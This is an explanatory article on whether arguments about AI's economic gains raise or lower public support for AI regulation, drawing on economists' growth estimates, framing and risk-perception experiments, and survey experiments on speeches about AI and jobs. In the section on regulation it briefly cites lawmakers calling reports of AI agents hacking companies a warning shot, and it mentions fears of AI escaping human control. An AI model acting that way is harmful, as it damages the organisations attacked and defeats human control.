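# Effects of economic-benefit arguments on public support for AI regulation

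## What is claimed about AI's economic benefits, and what is disputed

An economic-benefit argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that the technology will raise growth, productivity, wages or employment, offered as a reason for or against a policy. Companies and officials mostly use such claims against regulation. Critics reply that the gains will be small, that most people will not share in them, or that the dangers matter more. Whether any of these arguments changes what the public and politicians want done about AI is a separate question from which side is right about the economics, and the answer is hard to guess without evidence.

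Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push economic growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent and beyond. In September 2026, the economists Moll and Imas answered in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that rates above 10 percent are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. Over 15 years, growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles an economy, while 16.6 percent makes it ten times larger. Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth requires several conditions at once, including fast automation across the whole economy, buyers for all the extra output, and no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy much of the value.

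A listener who accepts this may conclude that rules slowing AI down will cost less than the industry says, and so want more of them. She may instead conclude that AI matters less than she had thought and hardly needs a new regulator. Moll and Imas's economic argument does not settle which conclusion follows. They are "extremely bullish" about what AI systems will be able to do, so a listener could also become less hopeful about AI's economic benefits while remaining just as afraid of the technology.

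### Two versions of the promise

The US government makes its own economic-benefit argument in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President. The president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) collected estimates of how much AI will raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. The estimates range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimates 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7 percent over the same period, and a paper from the Bank for International Settlements estimates 20 to 45 percent.

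The CEA thinks the lowest figures already look too low, because AI-related investment alone raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This is a weak reason, because the 1.3 percent measures the investment itself, before any gain in productivity (as a footnote in the chapter explains), and a building boom can produce little lasting benefit. The CEA is more cautious about jobs. Some studies find falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations such as coding and customer service, while others find no link between exposure to AI and unemployment. The CEA argues that AI can even create more work for people, but only if it makes workers much more productive, the savings lower prices, and demand then grows faster than the labour needed per unit falls.

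The CEA argues that excessive regulation raises costs and prices and holds back innovation, and that the administration's deregulation, in AI and elsewhere, could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades. Most of the research it cites against regulation predates ChatGPT, so that research concerns regulation in general and cannot be used to estimate what a safety rule for advanced AI would cost. The CEA's argument depends on two premises, that AI will bring large gains and that rules will prevent them. Showing that the gains are small weakens only the first premise. The CEA also sets aside artificial general intelligence, AI that could do all the intellectual work humans do, although the largest promises and the largest fears both concern that kind of AI. It does cite an estimate that the economy would then grow by 45 percent a year.

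Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a statement on AI and the economy in July 2026. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed it when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it in *We Must Act Now* (2026). In the four-sentence text, which appears in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and faster. They wrote that "large-scale job displacement" and "major gains in living standards" are both possible, and that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the change and steer it. They qualified every claim about the future with "may" or "could", so none is a forecast.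 They called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" but did not name any specific ones or ask for a pause.

John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to this. On a podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said he hopes AI will be a defining technology of the age, as the steam engine was, and that governments should therefore leave it alone until they see actual harm. He argued that economists should first identify a market failure and show that a rule would fix it, and that the signatories had done neither. Korinek had argued the opposite when the statement came out, saying that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" because earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt and AI may leave only a few years.

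Acemoglu signed, and wrote that steering AI "must be a first priority" because developers aim to replace people. His growth estimate is one of the lowest in the CEA's list, yet he wants more intervention, while an economist who is optimistic about the gains wants less. Two professors' views don't indicate what the public thinks, but they show that a belief about the size of the gains does not determine which policy a person supports.

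### Four ways to handle a benefit claim

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban the most advanced AI. In response, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), asserted that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for American families, and that a ban would sacrifice much of this (ITIF, 2026).

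A critic can dispute the size of the gains, arguing that AI will add less to the economy than its promoters promise, often because it is less capable than they say. Moll and Imas dispute the size without doubting the capability. Much of the quarrel among economists comes down to a single multiplication, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out:

productivity gain = share of GDP in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of the value

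Acemoglu uses inputs of 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent and estimates a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent and estimate 6.8 percent. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the results differ by a factor of ten. The evidence so far is not enough to tell which estimate is closer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs to date, but still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

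Other critics dispute who will gain. They accept that AI is powerful but argue that most people will lose jobs, pay or bargaining power. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers said at a meeting of union leaders in April 2026 that "a handful of billionaires want all the profits" (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026). Income data lend the complaint some support, though they do not measure AI's effects. Fortune (2026) reported in September that workers' share of US income had fallen to its lowest level on record, just as the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve were promising an AI productivity boom. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the divergence to productivity gains that largely came before AI.

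The dispute over how much AI will raise output is linked to the dispute over how many jobs it will eliminate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three futures for the United States, without estimating how likely each is. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher, nearly one in five workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, though wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI. Heavy job losses in the model therefore accompany rapid growth. A critic who says that AI will hardly raise output but will put most people out of work needs to explain how both could happen, perhaps by arguing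 that employers will replace people with mediocre machines.

Korinek and colleagues also say that if the effects turn out modest, existing institutions need only modest adjustment. For this reason, lowering expectations of AI's economic benefits might reduce demand for government action. However, this reasoning applies to retraining and income support and has little bearing on safety rules, because their model leaves out catastrophic risks.

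The last way is to concede the gains and say that the danger outweighs them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, did so in its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The preamble, reprinted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, grants that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". This concession covers tools but not superintelligence, so the signatories have not said what the world would give up by forgoing superintelligence.

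### Regulation, pauses and long-run dangers

Regulation means rules on how companies build or use AI while they keep developing it. Some American states have passed such rules for frontier AI, the most capable current systems. The lawmakers behind three of these laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). A pause is a halt or an enforced slowdown in developing the most capable systems. People can want strict rules without a pause, and someone who distrusts regulators might want a pause with few rules.

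Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would combine a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has its rules and review process in place, and ongoing supervision by that agency, according to the bill's summary. A poll that asks only whether people support the bill cannot show which parts they support. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

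A long-run safety argument calls for regulation or a pause to prevent a future catastrophe, such as loss of human control over AI or human extinction. Advocates often combine it with the argument about who gains from AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes a bill to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", which expresses both a grievance about wealth and a fear of catastrophe. The argument about who gains can also support a halt without any appeal to catastrophe. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders calls for a moratorium on new data centres until safeguards ensure that workers benefit. If support rises after a speech that makes both arguments, the speech alone doesn't show which one caused the increase.

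### Opinions, actions and votes

An argument can raise stated support without raising mobilisation, or the reverse. Stated support is what people tell a pollster. Answering takes little effort, and the pollster has raised the subject, so a large majority may favour a measure that few of them ever think about. Mobilisation is political action, such as signing a petition, attending a meeting or choosing a candidate because of the issue. A legislator is more likely to notice a few thousand phone calls than a ten-point rise in stated support among people who will never act. Who acts also matters. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, whose names carried weight because of where they worked, signed a request that the US government help build the means to slow development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

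Voters' opinions on AI are one influence on how a member of Congress votes, along with party leaders, donors, rival countries and the exact text of a bill. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump had just told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that America must win the race. Even an ally, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, declined to endorse the ban, though he praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, Roll Call reported.

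### How researchers measure the effect of an argument

In a survey experiment, researchers divide people at random into groups, show each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. One group might read that AI will make the country richer, another that it will destroy jobs, and a third, the control group, nothing about the economy. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, party and prior opinion, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the texts. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, chance often produces a gap of one or two percentage points but seldom one above four or five. A message test is a survey experiment that a campaign runs to find the wording that changes an audience's opinion most. Both usually record opinions minutes after a single reading, before people have heard any counterarguments.

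In a conjoint experiment, each survey respondent sees two imaginary AI policies side by side and picks one. The policies differ in several features, such as whether they include a pause, who enforces them and how much they would reduce economic growth. A computer sets every feature at random, so researchers can use thousands of responses to estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. If policies with a pause win 46 percent of the time and policies without one win 54 percent, including a pause lowers a policy's chance of being picked by 8 percentage points on average. Because this figure comes from comparisons between policies, a policy could lose most of its comparisons and still have majority support when people judge it by itself.

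Results of both kinds are given in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 50 percent of the control group favours a pause and 55 percent of those who read a warning do, the warning raised support by 5 percentage points, which is a 10 percent increase. Press releases tend to quote the larger number. The same distinction applies to growth figures. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the spread of broadband raised US growth by about one percentage point in the late 1990s, to roughly 5 percent a year. The economy therefore grew about a quarter faster than it otherwise would have.

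## Why disputing the benefits could raise or lower support for regulation

Disputing AI's economic benefits may raise support for regulation by persuading people that regulation would sacrifice less economic gain, or lower support by making AI seem too weak to need regulating. Support would also rise if listeners came to dislike AI more and therefore judged it more dangerous, or if an argument about who gains left them believing that AI is powerful but made them resent it. A single speech can cause several of these reactions in the same listener.

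### What a rule costs

A person who sees regulation as a trade-off will care how much growth it gives up. Suppose she believes a safety rule would forfeit a tenth of AI's productivity gains over ten years. If she accepts Aghion and Bunel's estimate of those gains, 6.8 percent, the rule eventually costs about 0.68 percent of output, or roughly $200 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. If she accepts Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent, the rule costs about $20 billion a year, so it looks ten times cheaper to her even though her view of the danger hasn't changed.

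This reasoning applies only to people who thought the rule would significantly reduce the economic growth from AI. Someone who assumed that testing a model before release would barely affect growth has little reason to change her view when she lowers her estimate of that growth. Some people think regulation will increase the gains, because customers and firms are slow to adopt a technology they do not trust. If the potential gains are smaller, regulation would add less, so these people have less reason to support it.

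### Judging risk from a feeling

Few people do such sums. Psychologists have instead found in surveys that people usually rate riskier activities as less beneficial. They see vaccines and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking and food additives as the reverse. Yet the actual risks and benefits of activities should rise together, if they are related at all, because people tend to ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless.

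In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported that American participants' ratings of the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies followed their general feelings about each item. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it tended to do the opposite. Slovic and others later named this habit of judging risks and benefits from one overall feeling the affect heuristic. But the 1994 data allowed another explanation. People asked how risky nuclear power is might weigh its pros and cons and report the balance. They would then give a low risk rating to anything useful without consulting their feelings.

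Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments to get past this difficulty. In one, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides, for their risk and their benefit to society. About half had no time limit, and the rest had 5.2 seconds per item, with a countdown on the screen. The inverse link between risk and benefit ratings was stronger under time pressure, although it should have been weaker if it came from careful weighing. The researchers measured the link by correlation, which runs from −1, where one rating always falls as the other rises, to +1, where the two rise together. Across students rating the same item, the correlation averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under pressure and 0.07 without.

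These figures are rough because there were so few students. When the researchers looked at each student's own ratings across the items, the gap between hurried and unhurried students was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and its statistical significance was borderline.

The other experiment is more relevant to arguments about AI, because the researchers told people about either the risks or the benefits of a technology and then asked them to rate both. They gave 219 students at the University of Oregon short texts on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about high risks, only about low risks, only about high benefits or only about low benefits, and rated both risk and benefit on ten-point scales before and after reading. Students in the low-risk group read that nuclear power has a good safety record and that federal regulators work on site at every plant,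 but nothing about its benefits. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

The text shifted the rating it addressed in the intended direction in only half of the attempts. In those cases, the other rating moved as the heuristic predicts 45 percent of the time, moved the opposite way 23 percent of the time, and otherwise did not change.

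*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the average change in the rating that each text did not address.

| What people read | Rating the text did not address | Change the heuristic predicts | Average change, ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
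| Risks are low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

The prediction holds in every row except the last, which is the one that matters to a critic of AI's economic promise. People who read that a technology has few benefits rated its benefits considerably lower but did not come to think it riskier. Finucane and colleagues had already found this in 2000 for two of their three technologies, nuclear power and food preservatives. In the low-benefit nuclear text, students read that nuclear power supplies only a small share of the country's electricity and that solar power, wind and energy conservation could eventually replace it, an argument similar to what a sceptic of AI-driven growth might write.

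The affect heuristic gives less support than one might expect to the idea that playing down AI's benefits will make people more afraid of it. Efendic and colleagues suggest two reasons why they did not find such an effect. News of a modest benefit may be too dull to change how people feel. Or people may have learned from experience that things of little use are seldom very dangerous. If so, telling people that AI has little to offer could even reassure them.

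In the same table, a promise of large benefits lowered perceived risk by about six-tenths of a point without mentioning safety. Companies that promise growth from AI might get the same result. A good rebuttal from a critic might still undo that reassurance, because real audiences have often heard the promise first, whereas the participants read about low benefits without having read such a promise. Neither team tested this, since no group read a high-benefit text followed by a reply to it.

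Warnings had the largest side effect, as people who read only about hazards lowered their ratings of benefit by a full point. An advocate who warns of an AI catastrophe may therefore reduce people's hopes for the technology without disputing any economic forecast. However, neither experiment dealt with AI, and neither team asked whether people wanted more regulation. The teams also didn't measure how the texts made readers feel about each technology, so the idea that feelings connect the two ratings is still an inference.

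### If AI is weak, its dangers look small

The argument that AI will add little to growth because chatbots invent facts and cannot finish an ordinary day's work also gives listeners a reason not to fear an AI catastrophe. A system cannot escape human control, or help someone build a weapon, unless it can plan and carry out difficult work. Support for regulation therefore falls, most of all for rules aimed at the most capable systems.

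The effect on support for regulation depends largely on how critics explain why the economic gains will be small. Moll and Imas expect modest growth from very capable AI, and their argument gives no reason to think AI systems are any safer. Critics who instead say the gains will be small because AI performs poorly, which is perhaps easier to fit into a speech, could lower support by implying that AI is too weak to be dangerous.

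Even then, the listener may still want some regulation, because some harms come from AI that works badly. If a government lets an unreliable program decide who receives disability payments, people lose money through errors that a more capable program might have avoided. Someone newly convinced that AI is overrated could reasonably want stricter rules on where employers, hospitals and officials may use it. She would have less reason to want a pause in developing new systems, since she expects them to disappoint anyway.

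### If AI is powerful but the gains go elsewhere

Critics who dispute who will benefit from AI avoid this problem, because their complaint depends on the technology working. For example, saying that AI will take over a copywriter's job implies that it can write copy. The listener therefore keeps whatever fear of AI's power she already had. She also expects a smaller share of the benefits, so she has less to lose from slowing AI down, and she now has a grievance against the people she expects to profit.

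It is less clear what she will want done about it. The most natural remedies for a grievance about pay and jobs are taxes on AI profits, stronger unions or retraining, and someone who gets those might be content to let development continue at full speed. Requiring companies to test whether their models can design pathogens would not help a laid-off copywriter, while a pause would at least delay the layoffs. The argument about who gains may therefore raise support for a pause more than for narrow safety rules, unless anger at the companies makes people favour any measure the companies oppose. Only experiments with messages about AI can settle how often that happens.

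### A worked illustration

A small model helps show when these reactions raise or lower support. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated the real values from data.

Let s stand for how powerful a person believes AI to be. AI of power s brings a benefit of bs and a harm of hs, in whatever units she uses to compare the two. Regulation removes a share r of the harm and costs a share c of the benefit. It also has a fixed cost F, which she pays however powerful AI is: the new agency, the political fight, her dislike of giving officials more authority. She supports the regulation if

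s(rh − cb) > F

The left-hand side is the net gain. Suppose h = 10, b = 8, r = 0.5, c = 0.25, F = 2 and s = 1. The regulation prevents 5 units of harm and gives up 2 units of benefit, for a net gain of 3. That exceeds the fixed cost of 2, so she supports the regulation.

Suppose a critic persuades her that AI will bring only half the economic benefit she expected, and her other beliefs stay the same. The regulation now reduces the benefit by 1 unit instead of 2, so the net gain rises to 4 and she supports it more firmly. Suppose instead that the critic persuades her that AI is only half as powerful as she had thought. Harm and benefit both halve, the net gain drops to 1.5, and she opposes the regulation. She expects half the economic benefit in both cases but reaches opposite conclusions about the regulation.

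Real arguments seldom change only one number, and "AI is overhyped" may well lower both b and s. If she halves both, the net gain is exactly 2, which no longer exceeds the fixed cost, so she stops supporting regulation. Even if she became convinced that AI has no benefits, she would not support regulation if she also came to think AI had less than 40 percent of the power she first supposed.

This result depends on the fixed cost, F. If F were zero, she would support the regulation however powerful AI was, because the harm it prevents would always outweigh the benefit it gives up. The claim that AI is weak should therefore reduce support most among people who want a good reason before they accept any new government programme, and have little effect on those who regard regulation as normal.

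Suppose a pause would remove 90 percent of both the harm and the benefit, at the same fixed cost as the milder regulation. With her original beliefs, the net gain before that cost is 9 − 7.2, or 1.8. This is less than the fixed cost, so she opposes the pause although she supports the milder regulation. If she halved her estimate of the benefit, the net gain would rise to 5.4 and she would favour the pause. She would still favour it, with a net gain of 2.7, if she also halved her estimate of AI's power. Her opinion of the benefit matters more here because a pause gives up more of the benefit than an ordinary rule does. A pause would probably also have a higher fixed cost, which would partly offset this effect.

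An argument about who gains from AI changes both the benefit and the harm a person expects. Suppose she now expects only half the benefit to reach people like her, and adds 4 units of harm from lost jobs. If the regulation would prevent half of that new harm, her net gain from regulation rises from 3 to 6. If it addresses only catastrophic accidents and not job losses, her net gain rises to 4, the same as if she had only lowered her estimate of the benefit.

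The model leaves out several things that could reverse these results. It assumes that harm is proportional to power, but many people who fear advanced AI think harm grows faster, because a system even slightly too weak to escape human control does not escape. If harm rises with the square of power, halving s leaves a net gain of only 0.25 instead of 1.5, and doubling s raises it to 16 instead of 6. Claiming that AI is weak would then weaken the case for regulation much more.

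The model also leaves out trust in companies. A person who learns that companies exaggerated the economic gains may stop believing their assurances about safety and want outside inspection. Or she may decide that their warnings about dangerous AI were part of the same sales pitch. Distrust of the government does enter the model, through r, because someone who thinks the regulator is incompetent will expect it to remove little of the harm, whatever the law says.

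Partisanship is also missing, and it can outweigh an argument's content. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum campaign on immigration. Arguments on either side strengthened voters' existing partisan loyalties. If AI becomes a similarly partisan issue, a claim about growth may do little more than reinforce the loyalties people already have.

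### Opposing arguments heard together

The public usually hears arguments about AI's benefits alongside competing claims. A company may promise growth while a union warns about job losses and an economist disputes both. Political scientists call the choice of which consideration to stress "framing." In much of their earlier research, they showed people a single frame and measured its effect.

In work published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman asked participants about a proposal to limit urban growth, an issue that sets protection against prosperity much as AI regulation does. Some participants read that the limits would preserve open space, some read about the economic costs, and others read both. Either argument had an effect when people read it alone. The researchers judged the strength of arguments by asking other people beforehand how persuasive they found them. When participants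 read two strong arguments on opposite sides, their opinions were close to those of people who had read neither. A strong argument outweighed a weak one, even when participants read the weak one more than once. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman separated the opposing arguments by days or weeks, and many participants then sided with whichever they had read last.

Competing frames also weaken framing effects in the wider literature. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2022) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions overall, but only small effects in the more realistic studies that presented competing frames.

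An experiment that compares people who read one text about AI's economic benefits with people who read nothing may overstate the text's effect in a campaign, where people hear both sides. Suppose a reply to the industry's promise of growth raises support for regulation from 50 to 54 percent among people who read nothing else. To measure the reply's effect in a debate, researchers need one group that reads only the promise and another that reads the promise and then the reply. If support is 44 percent in the first group and 46 percent in the second, the reply raises support by 2 points rather than 4, and support is still below the 50 percent found among people who read neither text.

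An experiment can also understate an argument's effect. If the control group has spent a year hearing on the news that AI will destroy jobs, one more paragraph about it will add little, even though the argument has already moved opinion a good deal outside the experiment. Still, an experiment may overstate what a campaign would achieve, because a campaign cannot make people read a text to the end.

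Framing has even smaller effects on behaviour. Amsalem and Zoizner found them negligible, so an argument about AI's benefits that changes opinions may still lead few extra people to sign a petition or telephone a legislator.

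## Experiments that promise growth or warn of job losses

The experiments on risk and benefit ratings dealt with technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 adults online in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Everyone began by answering questions about robots, AI and jobs. About 3,300 people then went straight to policy questions, while the rest first read one of three short speeches by an invented politician.

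In the optimistic speech, the politician says that automation and AI will raise productivity, create jobs and enlarge the economy, and promises to promote both technologies without letting "misplaced fears" get in the way. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicts fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower pay, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promises to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician calls the future uncertain, mentions both possibilities and promises both kinds of policy. No participant read that AI would do little for the economy, since even the pessimistic politician assumes that the machines can do the work and disputes who gains from it.

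### What the speeches did to demand for intervention

In the group that read no speech, 64 percent said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The optimistic speech lowered this figure by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic speech raised it by 6.7 and the balanced speech by 4.0.

Respondents also explained their answers in writing. The share who mentioned job losses rose by 12.1 percentage points after the pessimistic speech. After the optimistic speech, the share who gave pro-market reasons rose by 8.3 points, about three times the fall in demand for intervention. Many people evidently took in the promise of growth without changing their minds about whether politicians should intervene.

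The balanced speech put the promise and the warning in the same paragraph, yet it still raised demand for intervention by more than half as much as the warning alone did. This is a little surprising, because in Chong and Druckman's work on urban growth, two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. Either the warning was the stronger argument, or people had already heard about the gains and learned less from that half of the speech.

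The 2.6-point fall is the least certain of the three figures. It comes almost entirely from the United States, where the optimistic speech lowered demand by 5.7 points. The estimates for Germany (−2.4) and Italy (+0.4) are too small to distinguish from zero. In a simpler test that doesn't adjust for age, occupation and other traits, the probability that chance alone would produce an overall gap this large is 9.5 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold. The effect of the pessimistic speech is much more certain, although it also varied by country, from 2.7 points in Germany to 10.8 in Italy.

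The question was also ambiguous, because to "intervene" on AI could mean restricting it or subsidising it. The optimistic politician promises to promote AI, so a reader persuaded by that speech could still answer yes. Demand for restrictions may therefore have fallen by more than 2.6 points, with new demand for subsidies offsetting part of the fall. Each speech also combines an economic forecast with a policy promise, so the experiment cannot show which one people responded to.

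The speeches mainly affected people who initially disagreed with them. The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention only among people who had earlier written something pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the warnings increased concern about job losses mostly among optimists. In the Swiss referendum experiment, by contrast, arguments strengthened voters' existing loyalties. Parties in the three countries had said little about AI by late 2024, so most respondents probably had no party line to follow.

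### Constraints on big tech

After the general question, respondents could select any number of nine specific policies. Battiston and colleagues combined two of these, breaking up the largest technology companies and regulating AI and social media more strongly, into a category called constraints on big tech. The regulation option covered privacy, mass data collection, face recognition and the spread of information without consent. It did not cover testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and none of the nine policies resembled a pause in AI development.

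All three speeches slightly raised support for these constraints. Among respondents who passed an attention check, support rose by 2.4 points after the optimistic speech, 4.8 after the balanced one and 2.5 after the pessimistic one. If economic promises reduced support for regulation, the optimistic speech should have lowered it.

The most likely explanation is what the speeches had in common. In every version, the politician says that the response to AI will define the nation's character for generations, and ends by promising an economy "as humane as it is advanced". Readers therefore learned that a political leader thought AI called for a political response, while the control group read nothing like this. People may also tick more boxes about a subject after spending a few minutes on it, and support for education and redistribution rose after all three speeches too.

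Another possible explanation is that the groups differed slightly. People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and some quit at that point, more often those who were young, poor or less educated. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this and found much the same results, so the difference between groups probably explains little.

Both explanations apply equally to every speech, so comparing readers of the optimistic speech with readers of the pessimistic one is more informative than comparing either group with people who read nothing. The two groups barely differ on constraints on big tech (2.4 against 2.5). Support for a tax on robots was about 4 points higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. The optimistic speech raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points, while the pessimistic speech raised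 it by almost nothing. The forecasts about growth and jobs therefore changed people's views of policies directly about growth and jobs, but not their views on privacy and monopoly. The forecasts might well have had no effect on support for safety rules for advanced AI either, though nobody asked about those rules.

### Who would sign a petition

The survey also measured mobilisation. Respondents could choose one of three real Change.org petitions, which repeated the arguments of the three speeches, or decline to sign any. Almost 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent, or 320 people, did. Some of that gap probably arose because the polling company allowed the petition link only on the survey's last screen. Even so, fewer than one in ten of those who said they would sign did, so experiments that measure only intentions may overstate how many people will act.

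Just over half of the people who signed chose the balanced petition, 36 percent chose the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one.

Stated willingness to sign any petition fell by 3.0 points after the optimistic speech and by 3.5 points after the balanced speech. The optimistic speech mainly reduced willingness to sign the petition to protect workers, while the balanced speech mainly reduced willingness to sign the petition to promote AI. The pessimistic speech had no statistically significant effect. The researchers could not match signatures on the website to the speeches, so it is unknown whether any speech changed how many people actually signed.

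The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than these results. Two of the three speeches reduced willingness to sign, and the effect was clear only in the United States, where each reduced it by about 5 points. Warning about job losses led more people to say politicians should act, but it did not lead more people to offer to act themselves. The exception was people over 65, whose willingness to sign the worker-protection petition rose by 7.7 points after the pessimistic speech. That effect is large for its margin of error, but it comes from one of a dozen subgroups the researchers examined, so someone should repeat the study before a campaign relies on it.

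About two months later, 2,991 of the respondents took a second survey. By then, their answers about intervention or any specific policy no longer differed according to which speech they had read. With some 750 people per group, the survey was probably large enough to detect a lasting change of 6.7 points, but could easily have missed one of 2.6. A single speech, in the weeks around an American presidential election and the collapse of a German government, seems to have had little lasting effect.

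### Warnings about a person's own job

The pessimistic speech described a threat to the nation's workers in general. It did not make readers think their own jobs were in more danger, so they seem to have been concerned about the economy or other people. Researchers have also tested more personal warnings, with less consistent results.

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about how technology would affect either routine, repetitive work or white-collar, cognitive work. A placebo group read something unrelated. The researchers expected the news to increase support for regulating AI, especially when it concerned the reader's own type of job. On average people responded only modestly, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the predicted direction.

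Knowledgeable people may find such news easier to believe because they have seen what the systems can do. But the researchers could not assign knowledge at random, and people who know a lot about technology also differ from others in education, income and occupation, any of which might explain the result. If knowledge is what matters, a warning about jobs would influence a limited number of people for now, because only 24 percent of the control group in Battiston and colleagues' survey could pick out the correct description of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work.

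In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished manuscript from 2025, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig made the threat of job loss more vivid by showing workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Their one-sentence account doesn't give the size or direction of the effect.

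The split also suggests that the source of the threat matters. Someone who watches a machine do her work has something specific to restrict, while people who hear that unemployment may rise do not, and their views on welfare benefits probably rest on beliefs they already held about fairness and taxes. This could help explain why Heinrich and Witko's news reports had a weaker average effect than the pessimistic speech. Unlike a news item about the future of clerical work, the speech named culprits and promised a remedy.

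### Telling people that rules will cost growth

The White House economists argue against AI regulation on the grounds that AI brings large gains and that rules prevent them. The speeches dealt with the gains and hardly touched on the second part of the argument, which Alexander Kuo of Oxford and Aina Gallego of the University of Barcelona have tested directly.

In *Public Support for technology regulation*, Kuo and Gallego (2023) surveyed 3,500 people in each of five European countries (Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland) in March and April 2023. They asked about six policies, including giving workers more say over new technology, taxing firms that use robots or algorithms to do their employees' work, and regulating companies such as Uber and Airbnb more strictly. One group read only the policies. A second group also read that each policy could protect a group such as older and less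 educated workers, a third read that it could reduce economic growth or raise prices, and a fourth read both arguments.

The argument about growth and prices lowered support. The argument about protection raised it, but by less. When people read both, the two effects added together, so support fell overall. The pattern was much the same in all five countries, and among people in jobs at high and low risk of automation. The similarity between those two groups would be surprising if people supported such policies out of self-interest.

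Unlike most others, this experiment included a group that heard both sides. The cost argument still had an effect in that group, which is encouraging for opponents of regulation. But the two arguments were slightly unevenly matched. In the example about workers' say over technology, the protection argument concerned a minority of employees, while the cost argument concerned the growth and competitiveness of the whole country. People may also have learned nothing new from the protection argument. Anyone who reads that the government should make it harder for firms to adopt machines that cut jobs can guess that the purpose is to protect workers, but may not have thought about growth until reading about it in the survey.

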